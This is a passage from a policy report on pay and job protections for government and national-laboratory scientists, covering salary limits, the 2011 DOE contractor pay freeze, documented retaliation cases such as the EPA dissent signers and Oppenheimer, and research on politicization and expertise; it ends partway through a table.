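The aim is to pay "on-market-on-average", so a laboratory can pay a machine-learning specialist above the market average if it pays some others below it. The market average depends on which employers the salary survey covers. If the survey covers mostly universities and engineering firms, the laboratory will have trouble justifying salaries as high as those at AI companies.

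The contractor can add a sign-on bonus for people with critical skills and an annual bonus to keep them. It can also share a researcher with a university and pay its portion of the salary at the university's rate. In 2011 GAO found that DOE had limited influence over contractors' pension costs, because the contractors sponsor the plans and choose the types of benefits.

The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 limits how much of a contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. Congress set the ceiling at $487,000 a year and required it to be adjusted annually in line with wages, so it is now higher. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. A contractor can pay more than the ceiling, but it must find the extra money elsewhere, and a company that exists only to run one laboratory has little income apart from its fee.

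For most scientists, the reimbursement ceiling matters much less than the laboratory's salary budget. A laboratory could legally pay a researcher twice the federal salary cap, but it would then have less money for everyone else, and its managers would have to explain the difference to the researcher's peers who do similar work.

### One researcher and three offers

Suppose a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate and several years' experience applies in 2026 to NIST, a DOE laboratory and a leading AI company. The table shows the most NIST could offer without critical pay, assuming a recruitment incentive at the usual federal limit. The other two offers are invented to show how the rules work and are not estimates of actual pay.

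| | NIST | DOE laboratory | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual salary | $197,200 | $240,000 | $400,000 |
| First-year bonus or stock | $49,300 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| First-year total | $246,500 | $265,000 | $600,000 |
| Main limit on a higher offer | Federal salary cap | Market surveys and the salary budget | The company's own budget |

NIST can come close to the laboratory's offer in the first year by adding a temporary recruitment incentive, which totals $98,600 if the researcher agrees to stay for two years. NIST could pay this in two installments of $49,300 and stay just below the limit on total pay. If it tried to pay the full amount at the start, it would have to defer $42,700. After the two years, the researcher would receive only a salary at the federal cap unless NIST offered a retention incentive.

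With critical pay, NIST could offer a salary of $253,100, but it would first need OPM's approval. It could not usefully add a recruitment bonus, because the salary alone would reach the limit on total pay. The laboratory could make its offer without OPM's approval and keep paying the same salary in later years.

Neither public employer pays close to what the company pays in this example. The real gap varies with the person and the company, but the government acknowledges that one exists. OPM says in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent and Critical Minerals* (2026) that even $253,100 has not kept pace with private pay for certain exceptional skills.

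### The 2011 pay freeze at the laboratories

On November 29, 2010, President Obama proposed a two-year pay freeze for civilian federal employees to help reduce the deficit, according to the White House's *Memorandum -- Adjustments of Certain Rates of Pay* (2010). Less than three weeks later, Energy Secretary Steven Chu extended the idea to the department's contractor employees, who were not federal employees. In a letter to laboratory staff, *Salary Freeze for DOE Contractors* (2010), Chu said the decision was made in the "same spirit of shared sacrifice".

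The Department of Energy (DOE) salary freeze covered 75,000 contractor employees at 28 sites, according to Government Executive's *Energy to reinvest savings from freezing contractor salaries* (2011). Ferraro and Waddell, two DOE procurement officials, set out the terms in a memo to the department's contracting offices, *Freeze on DOE Management and Operating and Other Major Site and Facility Management Contractor Salaries* (2010).

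- DOE would not reimburse merit raises for two years.
- Contractors could still pay bonuses, but DOE would reimburse no more than it had in 2010.
- Raises for promotions and special adjustments could not exceed 0.5% of the payroll for non-union staff.
- Contractors could not give larger raises later to make up for the ones people had missed.
- Staff whose union agreements provided for raises still received them, and the freeze did not limit the starting salaries of new employees.

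The start date of the two-year pay freeze varied by laboratory. Jefferson Lab (2010) told its employees that the freeze would affect them in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. At laboratories that had already given raises in October 2010, it was to begin in October 2011, so it would last until autumn 2013.

The ban on catching up made the freeze cost staff more than a two-year delay in raises would have. A physicist who earned $120,000 and would otherwise have received 3% annual raises would have lost $3,600 in the first year and about $7,300 in the second, and then stayed on a salary about 6% lower than expected. A new colleague could negotiate a starting salary at current market rates.

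Chu did not need to change the contracts to do this, because they already required DOE to approve each year's Compensation Increase Plan. The department only had to tell its contracting officers not to approve merit raises. Ferraro and Waddell knew of no other agency taking similar steps, and noted that DOE had an unusually close relationship with its contractors.

The freeze applied to staff regardless of their opinions or results, so it was not politicization. But it shows that a contractor is free to pay market salaries only as long as DOE approves the budget. A Secretary who wanted to punish one laboratory could refuse its plan and cite the need for savings. Using this power against one scientist would be much harder, because the contractor decides how to divide the money.

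DOE's reason for the freeze also became less clear. Within a month of the freeze taking effect, the department was looking at ways to reinvest the savings, which angered laboratory workers in New York who had thought the money would help reduce the deficit.

### Bonuses for Schedule Policy/Career employees

Officials have more direct influence over the pay of individual civil servants. Executive Order 14410 directs agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for the employees it moved into Schedule Policy/Career, and OPM to create a presidential award program for them.

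AFGE objects that employees who "dutifully follow the administration's orders" could receive bonuses, while managers could fire anyone they considered insubordinate. The government replies that the bonuses are for "outstanding work" and that the order advances merit.

The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as good performance in a job that influences policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order lists "subversion of Presidential directives" alongside poor performance and misconduct as a reason for removal. The government's existing awards for senior executives reflect a similar view of merit. They are worth 20% or 35% of basic pay, and the President chooses the winners after boards review the nominations. In January 2026, Kupor wrote that the awards would recognize executives who had made lasting contributions "in implementing President Trump's priorities", according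 to Government Executive's *After scrapping it in 2025, the Trump administration is reinstating awards program* (2026).

Carrying out the President's program is a large part of a budget director's or legislative liaison's job, so it is reasonable to reward them for it. The same reward makes much less sense for the CDC epidemiologists on the list, whose best work may produce figures that the administration dislikes. The order doesn't explain how agencies should judge outstanding work by a scientist. AFGE's objection is therefore plausible for these employees, but testing it would require a record of who received the bonuses and for what.

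Schedule Policy/Career employees also lose some forms of pay that are harder than performance bonuses to use as a reward for compliance. Agencies can't approve new recruitment, relocation or retention incentives for them, or new student loan repayments, according to OPM's *Template for Executive Branch Agency Compensation Policies under Schedule Policy/Career*. Employees usually receive these benefits under a written agreement that states the terms in advance, whereas managers award performance bonuses after the fact. The restriction therefore leaves employees more dependent on their managers' approval, though it does not look like a deliberate attempt to make them compliant, since it applies to any job that the government excepts from the competitive service because of its policy character.

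An employee outside Schedule Policy/Career who loses a bonus for political reasons can complain to the OSC, because the ban on prohibited personnel practices covers decisions about awards. Employees in the schedule can't make that complaint.

OPM is also making bonuses more unequal across the rest of the civil service. In August 2025 it told agencies to reserve at least 60% of their bonus money for people with the two highest performance ratings (Government Executive, *OPM urges ‘objective’ ratings in employee awards under new performance rules*, 2025). In September 2026 it limited those ratings to 40% of employees and said the smaller group should receive bigger bonuses (Federal News Network, *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees*, 2026). That month it also made $25,000 bonuses easier to award (Newhouse, *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?*, 2026).

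The ordinary argument for these changes is that high ratings and small bonuses do little to encourage good work when nearly everyone receives them. But the changes also mean that employees stand to lose more if they displease a supervisor. An employee who misses a high rating may lose a large bonus and then rank lower in a layoff, since agencies must consider performance ratings in layoffs as well.

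### Pay and the freedom to leave

Higher pay could protect scientists' independence by helping agencies and laboratories recruit people who have other job options. Someone who could start at an AI company next month has little reason to fear dismissal. By this reasoning, the protection comes from the outside offer rather than the public salary. The NIST researcher in the example above would more than double their income by leaving, so an official could not credibly threaten them with financial ruin. A specialist on the same salary in a field with few private employers would be much more vulnerable.

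A scientist who can easily leave may resign instead of resisting. Suppose an official tells two evaluators to soften a finding. One, who has a mortgage and no other job offer, signs the revised report, while the other refuses and resigns. The second evaluator keeps their integrity, but the official can still get the same result by giving the work to someone more compliant. The resignation helps the public only if it hurts the agency or draws attention to what happened. Officials who want a smaller agency may even welcome it, as the resignation offers of 2025 showed.

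A higher salary should reduce the number of scientists who leave over minor disputes, but it also gives those who stay more to lose if an official can take it away. The type of pay therefore matters as much as the amount. A tenured NIST physicist on an ordinary salary of $197,200 can make the agency justify a pay cut before the MSPB. A colleague on critical pay earns more but could lose the extra money at the next annual review, and so may feel less free to publish an unwelcome result.

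At a contractor-run laboratory, the company controls individual raises and retention bonuses, so a DOE official who wanted to reduce one scientist's pay would need the company's cooperation. This is a barrier as long as the company's managers are willing to refuse.

Attractive outside offers can also create a conflict of interest for people who test AI systems, because the companies most likely to hire them may make those systems. An evaluator who hopes to work for one of these companies may resist a political appointee but still hesitate to publish a finding that would embarrass a future employer. Higher public salaries would reduce that temptation if they persuaded evaluators to stay, but the federal pay cap makes it difficult for NIST to offer them.

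## Documented cases of political pressure on individual scientists

Civil servants punished for political reasons have usually received a formal charge and a way to appeal, although some have waited more than a year for a ruling. Contractor employees have won cases too, but their employers can settle privately or describe a dismissal as a layoff. This section is limited to well-documented cases. They show how pressure works but not how common it is, because outsiders mostly learn of a dispute when someone complains, sues or talks to a reporter.

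### Criticizing policy in public

On June 30, 2025, employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, a "Declaration of Dissent" and posted it online. Nearly 300 people signed it, according to Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025). They objected to how the administration treated science and staff, and to decisions such as weakening drinking water standards for long-lasting industrial chemicals.

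Justina Fugh, the director of EPA's ethics office, wrote on July 1 that the employees who signed were exercising their First Amendment rights. The next day Nathanael Nichols, an EPA employment lawyer, advised managers not to take action against them, according to internal emails reported in *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning* (Bogardus, 2026). Nichols relied on *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision that protects government employees who speak as private citizens on matters of public concern, as long as their speech does not unduly disrupt their agency's work.

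On July 3, EPA put between 140 and 150 of the signers on leave. Zeldin said the agency had "zero tolerance" for bureaucrats who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda. Investigators searched employees' computers and email accounts and required them to answer a survey about whether they had used government resources to view or sign the letter. EPA eventually charged employees with "conduct unbecoming of a Federal employee", according to a letter from 22 senators published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026).

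The union at EPA estimates that the agency fired nine tenured and six probationary employees and suspended more than 50 people for two weeks without pay. The senators counted 20 fired employees, seven of them probationary. By these counts, EPA fired between a tenth and a seventh of the people it had put on leave.

Two of the probationary employees were biologists at EPA's laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota. One had received a performance award that spring for work that included a chemical toxicity database. The other was Stephanie Eytcheson, whose supervisor called the agency "extremely lucky" to have her. On August 28 Nichols warned again that firing signers could amount to illegal retaliation, and EPA fired both biologists the next day (Kaeding 2026, *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings*).

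Their lawyers argue that EPA chose probationary employees because they could not appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). This is plausible, since most tenured signers received only a suspension or a reprimand. But nobody has published the number of probationary employees who signed, so we can't tell whether EPA fired them at a higher rate. EPA also fired tenured staff, and reportedly said it chose the people it fired because they had "public-facing" roles.

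Probationary employees can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board on one narrow ground, that the agency fired them for partisan political reasons. Lois Starkey, a probationary employee, won on this ground in *Starkey v. Department of Housing and Urban Development*. The docket number dates from 2018, but the board did not issue its final decision until about six years later, partly because it lacked enough members to decide cases for much of that time.

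Tenured employees could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), according to a removal notice sent to one of them and released by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER, 2025). Six people did so in December 2025, claiming that EPA had violated their right to free speech and retaliated against them for their perceived political affiliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB* (2025).

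The appeals were still pending the following April. The two biologists also complained to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which was still investigating in July 2026. By then, they and five other former employees had sued in federal courts in Washington and Illinois, according to SEJ's *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings*. None of these proceedings had produced a ruling on the firings by that summer.

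EPA's press office responded to the emails by describing Nichols's advice as preliminary, and said it concerned the risk of a lawsuit rather than whether EPA would lose one. An employment lawyer interviewed by Bogardus pointed out that political leaders may have received other advice. Zeldin told a House committee in April 2026 that he had "acted on the advice of counsel". In July, three senior Democrats on the committee accused him of misleading them and demanded the documents (Borst, 2026, *Democrats accuse Zeldin of misleading them over fired dissenters*).

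EPA's union sued in September 2026, alleging that the agency had ended collective bargaining partly to make it easier to discipline the signers (Wagner, 2026, in *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). A ruling in New York the next month should help the fired employees, although it did not concern scientists. Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that the President's constitutional powers override the Civil Service Reform Act's limits on firing career staff (Wagner, 2026, in *Judge*). If the government had won, employees could have lost their cases even after proving that EPA broke the law on removals.

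Employees of other agencies signed similar letters in 2025, and their agencies treated them very differently. NASA and the National Science Foundation disciplined no one, according to PEER, which represents some of the fired EPA workers. The National Institutes of Health put one signer on paid leave for about six months, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen on paid leave for eight months. Both agencies then reinstated them. All these employees were covered by much the same civil service law, so the difference probably came from the agencies' leaders. The law gave EPA's tenured staff a way to contest their removal but did not stop Zeldin from ordering the punishments.

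The closest contractor case is that of James Doyle, a nuclear nonproliferation specialist who had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years. In early 2013 the journal *Survival* published his article arguing for the abolition of nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers had cleared it as unclassified. After a congressional staff member asked about the article, laboratory officials decided that it contained classified information. They searched Doyle's home computer and docked his pay. In July 2014 the laboratory laid him off.

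Los Alamos said it had run out of money for work in Doyle's field and that the layoff was unrelated to his writing. Doyle believed the layoff was retaliation. The earlier punishments make his suspicion reasonable, but about 17 months passed between the article and the layoff, and laboratories do lose funding for particular fields. Doyle contested the classification without success, and no known published ruling has settled why he lost his job.

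The EPA signers and Doyle had all criticized government policy in their own names. EPA had to state a charge against its tenured employees and defend it before the MSPB, and its internal emails later became public, whereas Los Alamos needed only to cite a lack of funds in Doyle's case. Doyle's article argued about policy rather than reporting wrongdoing, so the whistleblower rules for contractors fit his case poorly.

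### Reporting danger or wrongdoing

Whistleblower disputes at DOE sites are often about safety and cost rather than politics, but they are still informative because a contractor employee under political pressure would have to rely on the same rules.

Sandra Black managed the employee concerns program at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina, for the site's contractor, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions. Black, who was not a researcher, investigated workers' complaints. According to The Spokesman-Review, she said her superiors had pressed her to alter or close some of her reports. She spoke to auditors from the Government Accountability Office who were reviewing how the Department of Energy's contractors treated whistleblowers. The company fired her in January 2015.

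Black first complained under Part 708, DOE's own procedure. DOE dismissed the complaint, and she appealed (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, *In the Matter of Sandra Black*, 2015). She also filed a complaint under Section 4712, the whistleblower statute for contractor employees, which was then a temporary pilot program. DOE's acting inspector general sent the Secretary a report on this complaint (Stephenson, *Retaliation Complaint pursuant to Title 41 United States Code Section 4712*).

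In February 2017 DOE concluded that the company had fired Black for cooperating with investigators. It ordered the company to rehire her and pay her nearly $372,000 in back pay, benefits and damages, according to the Associated Press (2017). She was due back in her old job on April 1, more than two years after losing it. Black had an unusual advantage because the people she had spoken to worked for Congress, and GAO had described her dismissal in a published report before DOE decided the case. A scientist who had complained only to a supervisor would have had more trouble proving that the complaint led to the firing.

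The case of Eveline Emmenegger, a microbiologist at the U.S. Geological Survey in Seattle, is a rough federal equivalent. She reported serious biosafety breaches in the agency's research laboratories. The MSPB ruled that the agency had unlawfully retaliated against her, and it told the OSC to investigate the managers responsible and take disciplinary action, according to ES Magazine. DOE's order in Black's case was against her employer, but the board's ruling could also lead to penalties for individual officials. Such penalties matter more when the retaliation is political.

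Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, led about 100 scientists and engineers who were designing a way to immobilize radioactive sludge, according to Common Dreams (2015). In 2010 he told an independent federal safety board that his managers had removed him from the project for raising technical concerns. The board investigated and in 2011 reported a "failed safety culture" at the plant. Tamosaitis received money, but there was no finding in his own case.

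Tamosaitis also sued his employer, URS, and a federal appeals court ruled that he could take his case to a jury. URS settled in August 2015 for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing. Tamosaitis agreed to withdraw his complaints, so there was never a ruling on why he had lost his position.

GAO's July 2016 review, *Department of Energy*, suggests that these two employees did better than most could expect. The auditors examined 87 complaints filed under Part 708 at ten large sites between 2009 and 2014. In a random sample of 30 complaints, 22 of the employees seemed to have no lawyer, while lawyers wrote 26 of the contractors' responses. DOE usually reimbursed the contractors' legal costs unless the contractors lost.

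Winning under Part 708 did not guarantee a remedy. GAO noted that DOE did not have to order any particular action after finding retaliation, and that employees could not enforce any order it did issue. In 1998 a federal court dismissed a man's lawsuit seeking to make DOE enforce a $300,000 award against a contractor. The judge called the regulation "a mere milquetoast". Section 4712 is stronger on this point because an agency that finds retaliation must order a remedy, and the employee can go to court to enforce the order.

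In 20 years, DOE issued only two violation notices and one warning letter to contractors for retaliation. GAO was told that a contractor at one site used the Freedom of Information Act to get records of an employee's dealings with DOE's complaints office, then warned its staff at a meeting not to use that office. Complaints from the contractor's employees fell sharply afterward. At Savannah River, by contrast, some of the contractor's staff stopped trusting the company's complaints program after Black's dismissal. One asked, "What do you think they will do to me?" More employees took their complaints to DOE as a result.

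GAO could not generalize from these cases to all DOE sites, and the department has made changes since. In January 2017 it amended its rules so it could fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety. DOE has carried out four of GAO's six recommendations, according to GAO. It has only partly carried out the most basic one, to have an independent party regularly measure whether contractor employees feel free to raise concerns. In 2016 DOE had relied heavily on contractors' own surveys, some of which had response rates of about 5%. "The contractor should not be assessing themselves," Diane LoFaro, who helped lead the review, told the Center for Public Integrity.

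### Giving unwelcome technical advice

On September 1, 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than anticipated. About 20 minutes later the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham wrote that Alabama would "NOT see any impacts". The forecasters were responding to calls from worried residents, and they were right. Three days later Trump displayed a forecast map on which someone had used a marker to extend the storm's path into Alabama.

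On September 6, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, issued an unsigned statement that criticized the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms". The Commerce Department's inspector general later traced the statement to a White House request that Commerce officials had passed on to NOAA.

The forecasters kept their jobs, and nobody had tried to take action against them under Chapter 75. Its protections did not stop officials from contradicting a correct forecast. NOAA's scientific integrity policy, an internal rule against political interference with research, was more relevant. Craig McLean, the agency's acting chief scientist, was among those who complained under it. In June 2020 an outside panel found that acting head Neil Jacobs and former communications director Julie Roberts had violated the policy, but neither was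 punished.

The people who had defended the policy fared worse afterward. In the autumn of 2020 McLean asked new political appointees to acknowledge it, and one of them promptly replaced him as acting chief scientist, but he kept his permanent post as head of NOAA's research office. In July 2025 the administration placed on leave Stephen Volz and Jeff Dillen, two career officials who had worked on the investigation. NOAA said the reasons were unrelated to the investigation. The Senate confirmed Jacobs as head of NOAA that October.

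In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, was director of the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research center in Princeton, and a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. He was neither a civil servant nor a laboratory employee. In 1949 he had opposed a rushed program to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let him choose between resigning quietly and facing a hearing, and he chose the hearing.

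The charges mostly concerned Oppenheimer's past ties to communists, but one was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one on June 29, a day before his consulting contract expired. The procedure was unfair. Among other things, the FBI had listened in on his conversations with his lawyers, and the lawyers could not see some of the evidence.

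The Atomic Energy Commission could have let Oppenheimer's contract lapse and stopped asking for his advice. Revoking his clearance also shut him out of classified work elsewhere in the government and warned other scientists that they could be punished for unpopular advice. He lost his influence, but he still had an income because his private employer kept him on as director. A physicist at a company that runs a single weapons laboratory would probably have lost both. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, on the ground that the commission had broken its own rules.

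Both cases show the limits of protecting scientists' jobs. The Birmingham forecasters kept their civil service jobs and Oppenheimer kept his post at his institute, but officials still disowned the forecast and removed Oppenheimer as an adviser.

### Pressure on whole workforces

Officials can also put pressure on scientists without singling anyone out. In May 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) introduced an essay question for applicants to most competitive-service jobs. It asked them to name one or two of the President's executive orders or policy initiatives that were "significant to you" and to explain how they would help carry them out. Even someone applying to measure the properties of superconductors at NIST would have had to answer it.

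OPM told agencies not to use applicants' answers to the question as an ideological test. But an applicant who was rejected after giving a lukewarm answer would rarely learn why, so individual complaints were of little use in challenging the question. A union lawsuit got the question blocked for most federal jobs, but only after 16 months.

McKenzie reports that in May 2026 the administration set out a plan to make all federal workers sign nondisclosure agreements barring them from sharing "confidential" information. The plan's effect would depend largely on how that word is defined. Agencies have good reasons to protect trade secrets and personal data, but a scientist might think the term also covers an unpublished result or a suppressed draft. Since 2012 federal law has required such agreements to state that they do not override employees' rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector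 general. Even with that statement, a cautious employee who could not afford a lawyer might prefer to stay silent.

Don Kettl, a scholar of public administration, predicted that the Trump administration would not need to fire many people under Schedule Policy/Career and might just "make examples of a few feds", according to Bogardus and Northey (2026), in *Trump rattles federal workforce with latest order*. A senior official replied that employees who did their jobs competently had "nothing to be afraid of". A colleague said some EPA supervisors had already left to avoid losing their protections.

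The essay question did not apply to contractor-run laboratories, and the nondisclosure plan covers only federal workers, but DOE can influence the laboratories' language and programs through funding. In 2017 a project coordinator at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked Jennifer Bowen, an ecologist at Northeastern University, to remove phrases such as "climate change" from the summary of a DOE-supported project. The coordinator said the wording had to match the President's budget. DOE said it had no department-wide ban on the phrase. If that is true, the laboratory's staff, or the officials they dealt with, were trying to anticipate what the administration wanted.

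DOE was much more open about changing the identity of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado, which it renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies in December 2025 to reflect what it called a "broader vision" of energy research (PV Tech's *National Laboratory of the Rockies lays off 130 employees*, 2026). DOE owns the laboratory, so the contractor could not keep the old name.

An elected administration may change the mission of a laboratory it funds, and the new name did not require any scientist to alter a result. Still, it was a sign to people who worked on wind and solar power that their subject had lost favor. Two months later, the laboratory cited "alignment with DOE priorities" as one reason for its second round of layoffs.

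Civil service status did not prevent a similar change at EPA. In 2025 the agency replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the Administrator's office. An official has since acknowledged that the administration's priorities sway the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). Tenured scientists could have contested a dismissal, but they had no right to keep their office independent.

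### What the public can find out

| Case | Status | Protection invoked | Outcome | Main public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA signers | Civil servants | MSPB appeals, OSC complaints and First Amendment lawsuits | No ruling by summer 2026 | Internal emails, a removal notice and court filings |
| Emmenegger | Civil servant | Whistleblower law, through the MSPB | Won | Board decision |
| NOAA forecasters | Civil servants | Scientific integrity policy | Kept their jobs; nobody punished for the interference | Inspector general's and outside panel's reports |
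| Oppenheimer | Consultant | Security hearing | Lost in 1954; decision vacated in 2022 | Hearing transcript |
| Doyle | Contractor employee | Challenge to the classification of his article | Laid off | Mainly press reports |
| Black | Contractor employee | Part 708 and Section 4712 | Reinstated with nearly $372,000 | Inspector general's report and DOE decisions |
| Tamosaitis | Contractor employee | Complaint to the safety board and a lawsuit | $4.1 million settlement | Safety board's report and court rulings |

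Federal cases tend to leave more evidence. The MSPB and the courts publish decisions, and reporters can request an agency's internal emails because they are government records. E&E News' *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no 'concern'* drew on such emails. EPA may have released the best evidence in the case, Nichols's advice, by mistake, since it had blacked out the advice in an earlier release and says it should never have disclosed it.

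A contractor's records are harder to get, even for the government. In 2014 the Secretary of Energy's office asked DOE's inspector general to look into the dismissal of Donna Busche, another Hanford employee who had raised safety concerns. Two contractors withheld several thousand emails and other documents, mostly by claiming legal privilege, although their contracts required them to give such material to government auditors. The inspector general could not reach a conclusion, and DOE did not try to force the companies to comply.

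Some contractor cases leave a public record because DOE publishes its decisions under Part 708, including ones that employees lose. In 2020, for example, it rejected an appeal by a former employee of Oak Ridge's operator who said the company had fired her for telling DOE officials about planned changes to health insurance (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *WBU-20-0005 In the Matter of Mary Vanessa Black*, 2020). But a case appears among these decisions only if the employee files a complaint and doesn't settle it first. Many settlements forbid the employee to discuss what happened, and GAO found that DOE did not track how many of these cases its contractors settled.

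A count of published decisions would therefore probably understate retaliation more at the laboratories than at federal agencies. It would also miss many federal cases, because a civil servant who accepts a two-week suspension, or resigns before the agency proposes a removal, may leave no published decision.

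## Surveys and statistical studies of job security, politicization and expertise

Large studies of federal programs and employees link political control to lower program ratings, more departures among senior staff and less effort to build expertise. They provide less evidence about job security itself, because none of them compares tenured scientists with similar scientists who work at will. One of the largest also found that keeping staff who disagree with the President has drawbacks for agencies.

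### Why secure officials learn more

Much of what makes officials useful takes years to learn and has little value outside their agency. Bertelli and Lewis (2013), in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit*, give the example of knowing how to use an agency's antiquated database, which a private employer may not pay for. Knowing how to write regulations, by contrast, is valuable outside the agency too. An official who spends years learning agency-specific skills loses most of the benefit if fired, so one who expects to be fired may not learn them.

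*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models this problem mathematically as a two-period game between a legislature and an official.

1. The legislature decides how much discretion to give a new official.
2. The official decides whether to bear the cost of becoming an expert. An expert knows how a policy will turn out before choosing it, while anyone else has to guess.
3. The official chooses a policy within the limits the legislature has set.
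4. The official decides whether to stay or to leave for a better-paid job. An official who wants to stay succeeds only with probability *p*, which measures job security.
5. The legislature sets the discretion of an official who has stayed, and can give an expert more of it.

Some officials in the model, the "zealots", care about policy. The "slackers" care only about pay, so they never become experts and leave after the first period. Zealots become experts if they expect to keep their jobs and gain enough influence. Tenure gives them time to use their expertise, but they also need discretion to shape policy with it.

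With some terms grouped together, a zealot becomes an expert if

*B* + *p* × (*G* − *L*) ≥ *C*

Here *B* is the value to the official of using the expertise now, and *C* is the cost of acquiring it. *G* is the value of staying in the job with more influence instead of leaving policy to a replacement, and *L* is the pay the official gives up by staying. The simplified example below uses invented numbers, with *B* at 6 and *C* at 10.

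| Situation | *p* | *G* | *L* | *B* + *p* × (*G* − *L*) | Becomes an expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 11.4 | Yes |
| Insecure job | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 9.0 | No |
| Secure job with less influence | 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 8.7 | No |
| Secure job, but better pay elsewhere | 0.9 | 8 | 4 | 9.6 | No |

With the values of *G* and *L* in the first row, the official needs at least a two-thirds chance of keeping the job. A legal guarantee of tenure may not be enough, as the last two rows show, because an agency can still lose its experts' commitment by ignoring them or by paying much less than other employers.

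The model only partly supports civil service protection. The officials who become experts are those with policy views of their own, and they use their discretion to act on those views. Gailmard and Patty conclude that the legislature can have "politicized competence" or no competence, but not the neutral experts civil service reformers hoped for. The legislature may even do better without experts if policy is simple or if officials' goals are very different from its own. The model also leaves out the usual argument against tenure, which the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government summarizes as the worry that people who are hard to fire have little reason to work hard. It therefore explains how tenure could help but doesn't show that the benefits exceed the costs.

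The model fits research scientists imperfectly. A physicist who studies superconductors at NIST makes few policy decisions, so the nearest equivalent to discretion is control over research questions and methods. The argument also applies only to skills that lose some of their value when the person leaves. A scientist has good reason to learn general programming or statistics even in an insecure job, because other employers will pay for those skills. Using a model of pay and promotion, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) reach the related conclusion that the policies that keep committed experts differ greatly depending on whether private employers value their expertise.

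### Program ratings under political and career managers

If expertise depends on long service, programs run by career officials should perform better than programs run by political appointees, who serve for shorter periods. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) examined this using program ratings from the George W. Bush administration. Agencies and Office of Management and Budget examiners answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program, which produced a score from 0 to 100. Half the score depended on the program's results and the rest on its purpose, planning and management.

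Lewis matched 614 programs to the heads of the bureaus that ran them. He could establish how 242 of these people had been appointed, and about a quarter of them were career officials.

| Bureau head | Average score | Had worked in the bureau before | Average time in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career senior executive | 69.6 | 71% | 38 months |
| Politically appointed senior executive | 58.7 | 37% | 17 months |
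| Senate-confirmed appointee | 63.5 | 25% | 20 months |

Appointees tended to run larger and more expensive programs, which may be harder to manage. Lewis therefore adjusted for each program's type and budget, the kind of bureau that ran it and, in some models, the politics when it began. Appointees' programs still scored 5 to 6 points lower, roughly the difference between the 10th percentile and the 5th. The gap was clearest for Senate-confirmed appointees. For politically appointed senior executives, it was only about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

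Experience in the bureau and time in the post were associated with higher scores. Appointees had slightly more education on average and far more private-sector management experience, but neither was related to performance. This supports the idea that knowledge of a particular agency matters, at least for managers.

The main doubt is about the ratings, since the examiners worked for the President. Lewis argues that any favoritism would have helped the President's own appointees, so the true gap may be larger. But programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower than others, which suggests political views affected some ratings. The gap between appointees and career officials became statistically unreliable when he replaced the numerical scores with the budget office's broad grades, such as "adequate" and "effective".

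One of Lewis's less prominent results bears more directly on job security. Programs whose bureau heads served fixed terms, and so were partly insulated from the President, scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, a gap twice as large as the one between appointees and career officials. Only about 7% of the programs had such a head, and those programs may have differed from the rest in ways Lewis could not measure.

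In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis (2010) compared performance scores for 1,016 federal programs. Those run by appointees from the President's campaign or party scored lower than the rest. Other political appointees ran some of the remaining programs, so the problem may lie partly in rewarding political service rather than in appointing outsiders.

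Historical studies come closer to testing civil service reform because they can compare the same organization before and after it. In *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, Moynihan cites a study that found the postal system performed better after the 1880s reforms because fewer employees left, especially in election years. Another found that merit systems helped police departments reduce violent crime. Moynihan is a critic of Schedule F, and his review concentrates on the harm politicization does.

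The postal study is good evidence against patronage but weaker evidence for the present appeal system. Gailmard and Patty point out that secure tenure came from a series of executive orders in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, not from the Pendleton Act. Hearings like those before the MSPB therefore can't explain the early improvement in the mail.

### Who leaves after an election

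Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, used the personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They excluded political appointees, and the data did not cover the Defense Department or people in classified and other sensitive roles. They estimated how much more likely employees were to leave in a new president's first year, and how much more likely they were to leave if their agency's mission clashed with the president's ideology. For the second estimate, they used experts' ratings of agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative.

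| Group | Average share leaving each year | Change in a president's first year | Change when agency and President clash |
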